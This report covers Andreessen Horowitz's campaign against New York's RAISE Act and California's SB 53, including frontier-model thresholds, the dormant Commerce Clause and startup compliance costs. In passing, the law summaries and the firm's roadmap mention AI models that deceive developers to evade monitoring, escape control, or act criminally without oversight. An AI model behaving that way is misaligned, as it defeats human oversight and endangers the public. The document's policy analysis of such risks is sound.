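# Andreessen Horowitz's response to California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

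## The firm, its view of AI law, and the bills of 2025

Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) is a Silicon Valley venture capital firm that invests in AI startups and lobbies on AI law. In 2025 California passed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, and New York passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act. Both laws concern frontier models, the most capable AI models, which they identify by the computing power or money used to train them. Both centre on the safety framework, a developer's published plan for finding and reducing the risk that its models cause a catastrophe. The firm opposed New York's bill and criticised California's, arguing mainly that rules about how developers build models should be left to Congress. It also argued that differing state laws would split the national market and burden startups most.

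### What the firm has at stake

Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz run one of the largest venture firms in the world. In January 2026 the firm announced a little more than $15 billion in new funds, and Loizos, in *The Venture Firm That Ate Silicon Valley Just Raised Another $15 Billion*, put its total assets under management at more than $90 billion. Horowitz (2026), in *Why Are We Here?*, named AI and crypto as the technologies the country most needs to win, and wrote that America would probably lose its lead if the firm failed to push national policy the right way. Lobbying is therefore part of the firm's business plan. Stanciuc (2026), in *a16z has raised $1.1bn to invest in the physical layer of AI*, reported a further fund in August for chips, data centres and robotics.

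The firm has invested across the AI industry. The TechCrunch version of Loizos's article lists Databricks in infrastructure, Character.AI in consumer applications, and the large-model developers Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI. AI law can therefore affect the firm's returns in more than one way. Compliance costs that a very large company would barely notice can hurt a young company in the portfolio, and a law that binds only the biggest developers still applies to OpenAI and xAI.

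Andreessen Horowitz's funds run for ten years or more, and Matt Perault, its head of AI policy, argued in a podcast interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *a16z on Protecting Little Tech*, that a boom followed by a crash over AI harms would ruin the returns it seeks. That is a fair reason for a long-term investor to want some regulation, but it leaves open which kind and who should pay for it. Martin Casado, a general partner, was blunter about the firm's conflict of interest in late 2024. "I'm a venture capitalist, so clearly I've got a bias," he said in *A16z’s Martin Casado says he doesn’t want to drive the AI regulation conversation anymore* (Brice, 2024). He thought he should be one voice in the debate and that academics and technologists should lead it.

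"Little Tech" is the firm's name for startups and small developers. *The Little Tech Agenda* (Andreessen and Horowitz, 2024) introduced the term in July 2024 and called bad government policy the top threat to such companies. Collin McCune, the firm's head of government affairs, said on a16z's September 2025 podcast *The Little Tech Agenda for AI* that five people in a garage cannot comply with rules written for a company with a thousand-person compliance team. Perault added that many portfolio companies have no general counsel, which makes it hard for him even to find someone there to talk to about policy.

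Critics doubt the firm's "Little Tech" label. Techdirt's *VC Bros Claimed They Backed Trump To Protect AI* (2026) argues that the agenda was always about access and power. Perault himself raised another complaint on the September 2025 podcast, that the firm often sides with the big companies. He replied that it backs anyone who agrees with its agenda, large or small, and opposes anyone who doesn't. That seems a reasonable way to lobby, but it also means that "Little Tech" describes the companies the firm says it speaks for, not everything it owns.

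Three people do most of the firm's public speaking on policy. Jai Ramaswamy, the chief legal and policy officer, oversees legal work, compliance and government affairs, according to The AI Policy Podcast's *Andreessen Horowitz's Jai Ramaswamy, Matt Perault* (2026). McCune runs the lobbying. Perault joined in November 2024, after working on policy at Facebook and directing a university centre on technology policy, and wrote the two essays that explain the firm's position most fully. The firm also backs the American Innovators Network, a lobbying group, and helps fund Leading the Future, a super PAC (a group that may spend without limit on elections), but these groups' statements are not the firm's own.

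### "Regulate use, not development"

The firm holds that law should punish harmful uses of AI and not regulate how models are built. Perault (2025), in *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development*, supports this position with the history of the internet. Congress helped the internet grow without placing duties on its underlying protocols, such as TCP/IP for networking or SMTP for email, and the law dealt with unlawful services built on them. He also gives the example of a person who injures someone with a hammer, who is responsible for the injury even though no special code governs how manufacturers make hammers.

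Fraud statutes are the kind of law a16z accepts. If a criminal uses an AI system to cheat somebody, a prosecutor can charge fraud under existing law without examining how the developer trained the model. Perault wants governments to pay for technical training so that prosecutors can build such cases. a16z's *A Roadmap for Federal AI Legislation*, from December 2025, proposes that Congress state explicitly that existing criminal, civil rights and consumer law applies when AI is involved, and that the Justice Department look for gaps.

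Nathan Labenz, who hosts The Cognitive Revolution, raised mandatory safety plans with Perault while the RAISE Act was before New York's legislature. Under bills of this type, developers above some threshold must write a safety plan, publish it or give it to a regulator, and then follow it. Labenz thought this rather mild, since the companies would be judging their own work. Perault first got him to agree that such a rule targets development. The duty falls on the developer before any harm occurs, and it applies even if none does.

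Sponsors often reassure the firm that a bill would cover only five, ten or fifteen companies, which Perault called "the thing we fear most". In his view, a law written for a handful of frontier companies will help keep their number small, and the firm wants founders with five engineers to be able to aim for the frontier too. Whether a threshold has that effect depends on how the cost of the plan compares with the cost of the training run that triggers it. A modest paperwork duty would add little to the cost of a very expensive run.

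The deeper disagreement is about whether the law should act before or after harm occurs. Labenz objected that some harms are too large to punish afterwards. If a laboratory leak had caused COVID, he argued, a fine would hardly make up for ten million deaths. Perault replied that society did not react to the pandemic by making work difficult for every biologist, because the same research also yields cures. He said he didn't know the law in that field, which matters here because American rules require a laboratory to register and meet security standards before it may hold the most dangerous pathogens. The law thus regulates some biological research in advance while still leaving researchers a great deal of freedom.

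When asked on the September 2025 podcast whether future breakthroughs might make use-based law inadequate, Perault said that was "conceivable". He said existing law was a good place to start but probably not where things would end. McCune said he could not think of any case across the portfolio where the firm was arguing for zero regulation.

There is some evidence that the firm's own rule would hurt its investments. *Andreessen Horowitz is shaping AI policy* (Johnston, 2026) surveys 18 of them for the Midas Project, an advocacy group hostile to the firm. These include AI companion apps, which Johnston links to suicide, and a platform that hosts deepfake models. He says many of the companies knowingly broke rules. If he is even partly right, vigorous enforcement against harmful uses would affect companies the firm owns. This makes it harder to dismiss the "use" half of the slogan as a distraction,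 but it also gives the firm a reason to support enforcement less in practice than in its essays.

### Congress for the market, states for the harm

In *Setting the Agenda for Global AI Leadership*, Perault (2025) proposes dividing AI regulation between Congress and the states. The piece appeared in February 2025, just after the Chinese company DeepSeek had alarmed Washington with a competitive model. Under his proposal, Congress would regulate the design, construction and performance of AI models, along with liability for content and intellectual property. States would continue their traditional work of enforcing criminal, civil rights, antitrust and consumer protection law within their borders, and setting terms for matters such as insurance.

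Perault reasons that a model, like a messaging app, is used across state lines. He asks readers to imagine a phone that offers a different messaging service each time its owner drives into another state. A large platform could manage that because it has hundreds of lawyers and engineers to spare, but a startup would have to pull engineers off its product. He also argues that if American developers slow down, users will get their AI from abroad, possibly from China.

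In a16z's *Who Regulates AI?*, a conversation published in late 2025, Ramaswamy put the point in constitutional terms. He said the Constitution gave Congress power over interstate commerce because quarrelling states had nearly wrecked the union's economy. Kevin Frazier, a law fellow at the University of Texas who joined him and Perault, compared state rules on model development to letting California redesign every car engine in the country. He had no objection to California setting speed limits on its own roads. Frazier counted about 1,100 AI bills in state legislatures in 2025, but thought the vast majority were narrow and aimed at local concerns.

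The engine comparison shows that the firm's two rules can lead to different conclusions. The law regulates how manufacturers build cars, so if models are like engines, the natural conclusion is that Congress should regulate their development rather than leave it alone. Perault's February essay assigns any regulation of development to the federal government. The December 2025 roadmap goes further. It proposes that a federal office test models for dangerous capabilities, including help with chemical or biological attacks and the ability to evade human control, and it offers the firm's own version of a national transparency standard. The firm's position is perhaps best read as a ranking, with few or no special rules on development first, federal rules second, and state rules last.

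State legislators can reply that Congress hasn't acted. Perault said he understood the feeling, but that congressional inaction does not expand states' powers. His argument relies on the dormant Commerce Clause, the court-made rule that states may not unduly burden interstate trade even where Congress is silent. The argument also suits the firm politically, because no legislature would regulate model development as long as Congress passed nothing, which is the firm's first preference.

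### From SB 1047 to SB 53 and RAISE

The firm had already opposed a similar bill, SB 1047. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, wrote it to make developers of large models test them and guard against catastrophic misuse. *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill* lists attacks on critical infrastructure and the development of biological weapons among the harms the bill targeted. On 1 July 2024, Wiener sent a16z and the startup investor Y Combinator a letter headed *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*.

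a16z (2024) answered a month later with a long letter of its own, which disclosed that its funds held investments in nearly 100 AI developers. It objected that the bill made developers certify risks under penalty of perjury and let the attorney general seek the shutdown of a model. Fines could reach 10% of the cost of a model's computing power for a first violation and 30% for later ones. It also said the bill covered people who merely modified a large model, interfered with interstate commerce, and duplicated existing bans on bioweapons and large cyberattacks.

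The letter was less convincing on startups. Wiener had said that the bill did not cover models costing less than $100 million to train. The firm replied that young companies routinely exceed that figure, but its evidence was that many of them had raised more than $100 million, not that they had spent that much on one model. The letter also named three existing models above one of the bill's computing thresholds, made by Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its better argument was that training compute was growing about fourfold a year, so a fixed threshold would cover more developers over time.

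Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. Roll Call (2024) reported that Andreessen publicly thanked Newsom for siding with "freedom to compute". Casado said afterwards that he had been driving the conversation about the bill. But several members of Congress had written in August that methods for handling AI safety risks were still in their infancy, so the veto cannot be attributed to the firm alone.

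Newsom then asked a group of experts to work out what California should do instead. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Jennifer Tour Chayes of UC Berkeley led the group. Its final report, published on 17 June 2025, endorsed no particular bill but recommended a "trust, but verify" approach.

In the summer of 2025 Republicans in Congress put a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation into their budget bill, which could have made the state bills moot. Perault later said the firm had supported the moratorium. McCune was more guarded, saying that ten years was a long time and that the public had misread the text as a ban on every state AI law. The Senate struck the provision on 1 July by 99 votes to 1. McCune blamed the defeat on the choice of a party-line bill, which one or two Republican defections could sink, and on an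 industry that was "just not organized well enough". The first explanation fits the negotiations better than the final vote, when almost no senator was willing to defend the measure. McCune presented the firm's donation to Leading the Future as part of the remedy.

With the states still free to act, Senator Scott Wiener expanded SB 53, which until then had dealt with whistleblowers at AI companies and a public computing cluster. In a press release of 9 July 2025, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, he announced new disclosure duties for the largest developers and credited the working group's report for them.

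Assembly member Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes, both Democrats, sponsored the RAISE Act. It also addressed catastrophic risk from frontier models, and it passed the legislature before California's bill did. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it only after agreeing with the legislature on changes to be made through a chapter amendment, a New York practice in which the governor signs the bill as passed and the legislature enacts the agreed changes afterwards.

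| Date | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Wiener introduces the bill | |
| March 2025 | | Bores and Gounardes introduce the bill |
| June 2025 | | Both houses pass it |
| 9 July 2025 | Wiener adds the transparency duties | |
| September 2025 | Both houses pass it; Newsom signs on the 29th | |
| 19 December 2025 | | Hochul signs, on agreed changes |

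## May to October 2025: the case against New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. The vote was 58 to 1 in the Senate and 119 to 22 in the Assembly, based on the party counts in *RTFB the RAISE Act*, a clause-by-clause reading by Zvi Mowshowitz, an AI commentator who supported the bill. Opponents then turned to Governor Hochul, who could veto the bill or ask for changes before signing it.

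### What the legislature passed

The final text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), applied to "large developers", meaning companies that had trained at least one frontier model and had spent more than $100 million in total on computing power for training such models. A frontier model was one that took more than 10²⁶ computational operations to train, at a computing cost above $100 million. Developers were to price the computing power at average market rates and count only the final training run. Universities doing academic research were exempt.

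A separate rule dealt with distillation, which means using a larger model, or its outputs, to train a smaller one with similar abilities. A model distilled from a frontier model also counted as a frontier model if the computing power for it cost more than $5 million. Without such a rule, a developer could train a very large model, keep it in-house and release only a cheaper near-copy that the law didn't cover.

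Before deploying a frontier model, a large developer had to write, follow and publish a safety framework, which the bill called a "safety and security protocol". The developer could redact trade secrets and some other information from the public copy, but the attorney general and the state's homeland security division could ask for a nearly complete one. The protocol had to describe the developer's protections against "critical harm" and detail its tests for that risk. Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The harm had to result from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from a model acting without meaningful human intervention and doing something that would be a serious crime if a person did it. Developers also had to report safety incidents within 72 hours.

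Besides requiring paperwork, the bill did not let large developers deploy any frontier model whose release posed "an unreasonable risk" of such harm. "Deploy" included making a model available for others to use, modify or copy, so the ban covered the release of open-source models. Only the attorney general could sue. She could seek a court order, or a fine of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

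Legislators had already cut the bill back. An earlier version printed by the New York State Senate required a yearly independent audit, protected whistleblowers and applied to distilled models regardless of cost. Legislators had removed the audits and whistleblower protections by June, but critics kept mentioning audits and outside review for months.

### The campaign and the sponsors' replies

The American Innovators Network (AIN), a lobbying group that a16z backs, sent lawmakers a memo against the RAISE Act and two other AI bills near the end of the legislative session. City & State's *‘Little tech’ lobby starts campaign against AI regulation bills* (2025) reported that the group planned to spend at least six figures on advertising, lobbying and fieldwork. The memo warned that teachers, students and people who support victims of domestic violence could face rules meant for companies like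 OpenAI. The RAISE Act, at least, put no duties on any of these people.

*An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch*, published in October by the AI policy newsletter Transformer, cited state records showing that AIN had contracts with lobbying firms worth more than $250,000 for the year. One contract, with J Strategies, covered "hyperlocal activation services", which included recruiting supporters and organising petitions. The article also reported that AIN had spent more than $100,000 on digital advertising against the RAISE Act and other New York bills. Almost $60,000 of that went on Google ads about the RAISE Act, which Google had shown more than six million times. Some of AIN's Facebook ads gave readers a form letter to send to the governor.

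AIN said on its campaign page, *Protect New York's Tech Economy*, that hundreds of thousands of New York jobs were at risk, but in its ads on X it said thousands. The page gives no source for the larger figure, and one seems unlikely to exist, given how few companies the bill applied to.

The firm's own statements were milder but similar in substance. a16z's *The Precautionary Empire* grouped the RAISE Act with a California bill, AB 1018, as burdensome rules that could lock out "the next generation of builders". Transformer's *Tech's scared of the RAISE Act* reported in June that Alex Bores, the RAISE Act's Assembly sponsor, had accused a16z representatives of calling New York's members of Congress and asking them to speak out against the bill. The claim rests on Bores's word. Members of Congress had no vote on the bill, though they could have embarrassed a Democratic governor. Mowshowitz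 attributed the opposition memo to a16z, but City & State named AIN as the sender.

Bores first responded to the campaign by criticizing a16z for hiring Daniel Penny, whom a jury had acquitted over a death on the New York subway, and did not address the memo. Andrew Gounardes, the Senate sponsor, compared the bill to seatbelts and airbags and complained that the loudest voices in tech had paid for Donald Trump's campaign. By October, Bores had told Transformer that he had sent the leading AI companies a draft a year earlier and another in December 2024, and that some had engaged seriously. He said venture capital groups in California had declined to propose edits and were now paying to kill the bill.

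He also argued that a law was needed. AI companies had made voluntary safety commitments to the White House in 2023, but in his view they had failed to keep them because they released models without public safety documents. A company under pressure to meet a quarterly target or raise money has a strong incentive to take shortcuts on its own safety plan. This is a reply to AIN's complaint that the bill duplicated what many developers already did. If they already did it, a legal duty would add little to their work, and it would matter most when they were tempted to stop.

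### Would every startup be covered?

AIN stated on its campaign page that "every startup will eventually be covered", arguing that the $100 million threshold counts spending over a company's whole life, including all the research behind its models. Perault had made a similar argument to The Cognitive Revolution, saying that a startup that built several $25 million models would in time pass $100 million in total and become a large developer.

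AIN was right that the total had no time limit, but only spending on frontier models counted toward it, and a $25 million model was not a frontier model unless the company had distilled it from one. A startup could train a hundred ordinary $25 million models without taking on any obligations under the bill. Research spending did not count either, because the bill measured only the final training run. AIN was also wrong that more companies would reach the threshold as training became more efficient. More efficient training makes a given model cheaper, which moves it further below a threshold set in dollars, so companies would cross it by spending more.

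The claim has some merit when applied to distillation. A startup that distilled five models from frontier models, at $25 million each, would have spent $125 million on frontier models as the bill defined them, which is above the bill's $100 million threshold. At just over $5 million each, it would need about twenty models to reach the threshold. Each model would also need abilities "similar or equivalent" to those of the larger model, which many small distilled models lack. Mowshowitz asked OpenAI's o3-pro how many existing models met this description, and its answer was that there were probably none. Its guess for 2029 was that about six companies might be covered for distillation alone, in addition to about six that trained the largest models. A chatbot's forecast is weak evidence, but AIN didn't provide a count of its own.

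Some startups aim for the frontier. Transformer gave the example of Safe Superintelligence, a company founded by the researcher Ilya Sutskever, which is thought to be doing large training runs without any revenue. The RAISE Act would have covered a company like that. Perault preferred a threshold based on revenue, arguing that companies with large sales can pay for compliance, while those with large computing bills may not be able to. His argument was reasonable, and New York later replaced the spending test with a revenue test, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, one of the companies the bill was aimed at, also thought that the bill posed a real risk to smaller companies and that some of its key definitions were too broad or unclear.

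A more careful version of the startup argument does not depend on the bill covering startups. Engine, a group that speaks for startups, asked Hochul in August to veto the bill. It argued in its *Startup News Digest 08/15/25* (2025) that developers would release fewer models, especially open-source ones, if the law held them responsible for what users did, leaving startups with less to build on. The AI Alliance, an association that promotes open-source AI, made the same objection. The bill did limit this responsibility by counting harm caused by another person against the developer only if the developer's conduct was a substantial factor, the misuse was a foreseeable and probable consequence, and reasonable precautions could have prevented it. The release ban was still a serious matter for a company that publishes a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), because it cannot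 take them back and users can strip out the model's safeguards.

### The constitutional argument

On 2 September 2025 the firm set out its legal case in *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI* (Perault and Ramaswamy, 2025), which argued that several state AI bills, including the RAISE Act, might violate the dormant Commerce Clause. Its main California example was AB 1018, which would require developers to evaluate their systems for discriminatory effects and submit to outside audits. The essay did not discuss SB 53 by name, so it is only indirect evidence of the firm's view of that bill.

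Courts have read the Commerce Clause to bar states from discriminating against businesses from other states, regulating conduct wholly outside their borders, or burdening interstate trade far out of proportion to the local benefit. Perault and Ramaswamy relied on the last two rules, since few AI bills treat out-of-state businesses worse than local ones.

The test for excessive burdens is called Pike balancing, after *Pike v. Bruce Church*, a 1970 case. Arizona required growers to pack cantaloupes in the state in an approved way, even if the fruit was going elsewhere. The Supreme Court struck down the rule because it placed a large burden on trade and did little for Arizona. A challenger must show that the burden is "clearly excessive" in relation to the local benefits, so a law survives if its burden only somewhat outweighs its benefits.

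*National Pork Producers Council v. Ross*, decided in 2023, made this harder to show. California had banned the sale of pork from pigs kept in cruelly small spaces, and nearly all the affected farms were in other states. The producers said compliance would raise their costs by 9.2%, or $290 million to $348 million in total. The Court upheld the law anyway. Justice Gorsuch reasoned that a farmer could change all his operations, keep a separate line of pork for California, or stop selling there, and that farmers could pass at least some of the cost on to consumers. Three justices wanted to abolish *Pike* balancing, but the other six kept it.

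Perault and Ramaswamy write that a majority of the justices found the burden too small. But Paul Mezzina, one of three appellate lawyers Perault interviewed for a16z's *The Dormant Commerce Clause, Explained* before Hochul signed the bill, said that only four justices accepted that a producer's freedom to change its methods removes the burden, and that five disagreed. Lower courts may still have to follow the four under the rule for reading divided decisions. The firm's position is therefore a little stronger than its essay suggests, though it is unclear by how much.

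*Ross* also hurt the firm's case under the second rule, against regulating conduct elsewhere. Perault and Ramaswamy objected that New York's threshold depended on the cost of training a model, wherever the training took place, and that developers in Seattle or Austin would have to publish documents about work done there. But California's pork law also depended on what happened on farms in Iowa, and the Court held that such practical effects were not enough to strike it down. Mezzina distinguished laws like that from those that directly regulate conduct in another state. California may ban the sale of certain pork in California, but a California law against raising pigs a certain way in Iowa would raise serious questions.

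The RAISE Act falls somewhere between these. It applied only to models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in New York, which tied it to the state. But once a model was covered, the text did not clearly limit the duties to its release in New York. William Jay, another of the lawyers, saw a problem in any law that stops a company from marketing a model anywhere until it has filed papers with one state. He granted that the filing "may not seem like a very large burden" and might not be much of an obstacle under a simple weighing of costs and benefits. Allon Kedem, the third, thought state courts might avoid the problem by reading such laws to cover only what happens inside the state.

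AIN's own lawyers were similarly cautious. Arnold & Porter's memo for the group, *Restrictions under the Dormant Commerce Clause on State Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), advised that states are on "relatively firm ground" when they regulate AI developed, deployed or sold within their borders. Laws that reach development elsewhere are more vulnerable to challenge, though a state has a stronger case if the effects within its borders are significant. New York could argue that a biological attack on its residents would meet that test. The memo also noted that Pike challenges rarely succeeded even before *Ross*, and that a challenger now needs "something more than mere compliance costs".

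### The developer in Washington State

Perault and Ramaswamy's strongest example is an open-source developer in Washington State that trains its model there and publishes it for anyone to download. Somebody else then uses the model to run a service in New York. Because the model is operating in New York, the RAISE Act applies to the developer, even though it has no customers there and never chose to enter the market.

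This developer has none of the pork farmer's options. It cannot leave New York, because users could easily ignore a licence that forbids use there. It cannot make a separate New York version, because its safety plan describes one model that is the same everywhere. It cannot raise its price, because it gives the model away. It could also lose the right to publish the model at all, which would affect users in every state.

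The example is good but needs some correction. Perault and Ramaswamy describe "a plaintiff in New York" stopping the release, but only the attorney general could bring a case. They also don't remind the reader that the developer would need to have spent more than $100 million on training, and few people would picture a company of that size when they read about Little Tech. The ban applied only if the developer's own release created an unreasonable risk, so a stranger's misuse in New York would not be enough by itself for the ban to apply.

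The lawyers still agreed that open source is the harder case. Kedem pointed out that a company offering its model through a website can often block users by location (geofencing), but that a developer may lose all such control once others can download and reuse its model. Mezzina recalled a dispute over a California law on closed captions for CNN's online videos, which California defended by arguing that CNN could show the captions only to Californians. Arnold & Porter concluded that a Pike claim is relatively unlikely to succeed where a company can separate its markets in this way. It thought the outcome was unclear for free, open-source models, because a court might treat giving a product away as just one way of doing business, and the Constitution does not protect particular ways of doing business.

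Perault and Ramaswamy tried to extend the point about price to closed models by noting that all the leading ones have free versions. They warned that if a court ignored this, a New York law could end free access to AI for every American. This argument is much weaker, because the companies they name also sell access to their models and so have prices they could raise.

### Weighing benefits that nobody has measured

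Pike balancing also requires a judge to consider what the law achieves. Perault and Ramaswamy thought the RAISE Act would achieve very little, writing that it did not contain "a single provision" strengthening protection against unsafe or harmful use and that a malicious developer could comply by going through the procedures. But earlier in the same essay, they quote the bill's requirement that developers "implement appropriate safeguards". A developer that completed all the paperwork but released a model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm would still have broken the law.

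Their doubts about the safety plans themselves are more reasonable. Nobody had shown that publishing such a plan prevents accidents, and work on remote catastrophes might take effort away from ordinary safety problems. Nathan Labenz, who was sympathetic to the bill, conceded to Perault that the plans were not a strong barrier against disaster. He valued them because they would keep the public from "flying blind" about what the leading companies were doing. That benefit is hard to quantify, and Mezzina said courts look hardest at laws whose benefits seem speculative. He gave the example of Iowa, which banned the 65-foot trucks that neighbouring states allowed. The Court did not believe the longer trucks were any more dangerous than the 55-foot trucks Iowa permitted.

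The following spring, the firm's own policy lawyers, Ramaswamy and Perault (2026), acknowledged in *The Evidence Gap* that judges "almost never have the data" to do Pike balancing well. They observed that even in *Pike*, the Court gave no method for measuring the burdens or the benefits. They asked how a judge should compare economic fragmentation with better cybersecurity, and whether a law with $3 of costs for every $1 of benefit would be clearly excessive. Among other remedies, they proposed that legislators publish estimates of costs and benefits with each bill, that a federal office analyse state laws, and that companies report their compliance costs anonymously.

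These are sensible proposals, and they come with an admission that better evidence could help defend some state laws as well as defeat others. But they also expose a weakness in the September essay. It argued that the costs of laws like the RAISE Act might substantially outweigh the benefits, but its main figures concerned other legislation. One came from a study of small companies' profits under Europe's privacy law, and the other was an estimate of what AB 1018 would cost local governments. The challenger has to prove that a law's burden is excessive, so missing data will usually help the state.

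Two responses addressed the policy argument behind the constitutional one, but not the constitutional question itself. An essay in Lawfare (2025), a legal affairs publication, accepted that uniform federal rules usually make for better law, but argued that insisting on them for AI safety was a mistake as things stood in June 2025. It also said the RAISE Act handled the usual worries about state laws, including harm to small startups, fairly well. Gounardes was blunter in October, when he told Transformer that Congress couldn't "legislate its way out of a paper bag".

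In April 2026 xAI, one of a16z's investments, filed a federal suit against Colorado's AI Act, partly on dormant Commerce Clause grounds, so a court may have to answer part of this question. Colorado's law deals with discrimination by AI systems rather than catastrophic risk, and it has no clause limiting it to conduct or sales in the state. The RAISE Act had such a clause, so a victory for xAI on that point would not necessarily apply to New York's law. It would be a bigger problem for California because SB 53, as Perault told the three lawyers, also lacks such a clause.

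## September 2025: California's SB 53 and the claim of a fifty-state patchwork

Governor Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, while the RAISE Act was still waiting for Hochul's decision. SB 53 was the milder of the two. It does not forbid the release of any model, and most of its duties are to document something and then publish it or send it to the state. *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a client note from the law firm Goodwin, gave the law's effective date as 1 January 2026.

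### Who must do what

The statute, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), sorts companies by computing power and then by revenue. A "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computational operations. The total includes later fine-tuning, which is further training that adapts an existing model. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates had combined revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. A company has to meet both tests before the heavier duties apply, although Mintz's *California’s SB 53 and Emerging AI Regulation* (2025), a law firm's guide for founders, describes them as alternatives.

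SB 53 addresses catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

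Every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, must publish a short transparency report when it releases a new model. The report lists the model's release date, languages, kinds of output, intended uses and restrictions, along with the developer's website and a way to contact it. The developer must also tell California's Office of Emergency Services about any "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, or alert a suitable authority within 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger. Such incidents include a loss of control that injures someone, and a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, if the deception materially raises catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. Developers may not mislead the public about catastrophic risk or punish employees who handle these risks for reporting a serious danger or a breach of the law.

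Large developers must also write, publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must explain how the company decides that a model is dangerous, how it responds, how it uses outside assessors, how it protects unreleased model weights from theft, and how it manages risks from models it uses only internally. Developers choose their own approach, and California sets no minimum level of safety, but a developer that breaks its own framework violates the law. Each new model's transparency report must summarise the company's risk assessments and their results. Developers must also send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of risks from internal use every three months, unless they set another reasonable schedule.

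The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue for it. A California Assembly committee analysis shows that an earlier version of the bill set the maximum at $10 million, which is probably why secondary accounts give different figures. The section on fines names only large developers.

### McCune's statement

Collin McCune responded for the firm in a statement quoted in *California Signed A Landmark AI Safety Law. What To Know About SB53* (Lima-Strong, 2025). He said SB 53 included "some thoughtful provisions that account for the distinct needs of startups". He did not name them in the quoted passage, but the $500 million threshold was likely one, since a16z had been asking legislators to base thresholds on revenue. He objected that the law regulated how developers build the technology, which risked "squeezing out startups, slowing innovation, and entrenching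 the biggest players". He wanted the federal government to lead, and called recent talks with the House and Senate about a national standard encouraging.

McCune told Reuters that "the biggest danger of SB 53" was the precedent it set for states to lead in governing a national market, according to GovTech's *Newsom Signs Hot-Button AI Frontier Bill*. He said the result would be "a patchwork of 50 compliance regimes" that startups could not afford to navigate. *California Builds AI Regulatory Regime* also quotes him repeating the firm's view that states should target harmful uses instead.

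Other companies responded more favorably to the bill. KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes* reported that Anthropic had endorsed it and that Jack Clark praised its balance while calling federal standards "essential to avoid a patchwork". OpenAI had warned Newsom about duplicate requirements, but Nolan's (2025) *California governor signs landmark AI safety law* reported that the company told news outlets it was pleased to see a "critical path toward harmonization with the federal government". Meta called the law "a positive step". CCIA and the Chamber of Progress, trade groups with some of these companies as members, had urged Newsom to veto it.

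Clark and McCune both worried about a patchwork of state laws but disagreed about what to do while Congress had passed nothing. Anthropic argued that powerful AI "won't wait for consensus in Washington".

McCune's complaint about a patchwork combines two claims. The first is that SB 53 itself burdens startups. The second is that the law will encourage many states to pass differing laws, which together will burden startups even if no single one does.

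### A startup and a large developer under SB 53

Suppose a company of 40 people trains its own model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations and earns $60 million a year. Under SB 53, it is a frontier developer but not a large one. It has to publish the short transparency report, which would fit on one web page and can be part of the model card that developers often publish anyway. It also has to report serious incidents and tell the relevant employees about their rights through a posted notice or a yearly letter. It does not need a safety framework or have to send the state regular reports. SB 53 sets no fine if the company fails to publish its transparency report, though an employee who suffers retaliation can sue.

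Very few startups would train models at even this scale. Thomas Woodside, whose group Secure AI Project co-sponsored the bill, told Nolan that fears for startups were "overblown", because such training costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Guido Appenzeller, an investing partner at a16z, pointed out in the firm's *What Counts as an AI Startup?* that a few PhD students can sometimes raise more than $100 million. Both may be right, since a company with very few staff can still be well funded.

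Appenzeller's better objection was that most startups in the firm's portfolio don't train a model from scratch. They adapt somebody else's open-source model, often without knowing how much computing went into the original. He asked whose computing operations should count. SB 53 largely resolves this, because it defines a frontier developer by the computing power that "the person has used, or intends to use". A startup that lightly fine-tunes another company's huge model would most naturally fall outside the law, although the instruction to include the original training run leaves some room for argument.

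He also called any fixed computing threshold "a time bomb", because chips keep getting faster. By his figures, Nvidia's H100 chip performs about four quadrillion operations a second, a thousand times more than chips of ten years earlier. At that speed, a single H100 would need about 790 years to reach 10²⁶ operations. If chips improve another thousandfold, one chip would need less than ten months. His point holds on that projection, but a startup that crossed the threshold would have to produce little more than the one-page report. The statute requires California's Department of Technology to recommend updates to the definitions every year, though the legislature would have to adopt them.

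The firm prefers a revenue threshold but found a problem with California's. Appenzeller described a company that reached an annual run rate of $500 million after about 15 months of sales, with only tens of employees. Perault said this would put it in the same compliance category as Google. But the company would also need to have trained a frontier model, and a run rate is usually one recent month's sales multiplied by twelve, not a year's revenue. If sales began in January and grew by the same amount every month, the company would earn about $217 million in its first calendar year and $617 million in its second. It would become a large developer at the start of the third year, nine months after reaching the run rate. Perault granted that legislators could fairly expect a company with that much money to hire a lawyer.

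A developer with $10 billion in revenue that releases two frontier models a year would have to maintain its framework, publish two sets of risk summaries and normally send the state four summaries of internal risks. It would also have to run an anonymous channel for employees' concerns, with monthly updates to anyone who uses it. This is real work, but a company of that size can easily pay for it. The maximum fine for a violation would be 0.01% of its revenue. Miles Brundage, formerly head of policy research at OpenAI, thought the penalties relatively weak even compared with those in the EU's AI Act. The direct costs therefore fall mostly on companies that can afford them, and the criticism that SB 53 does too little to large developers seems stronger than the criticism that it crushes small ones.

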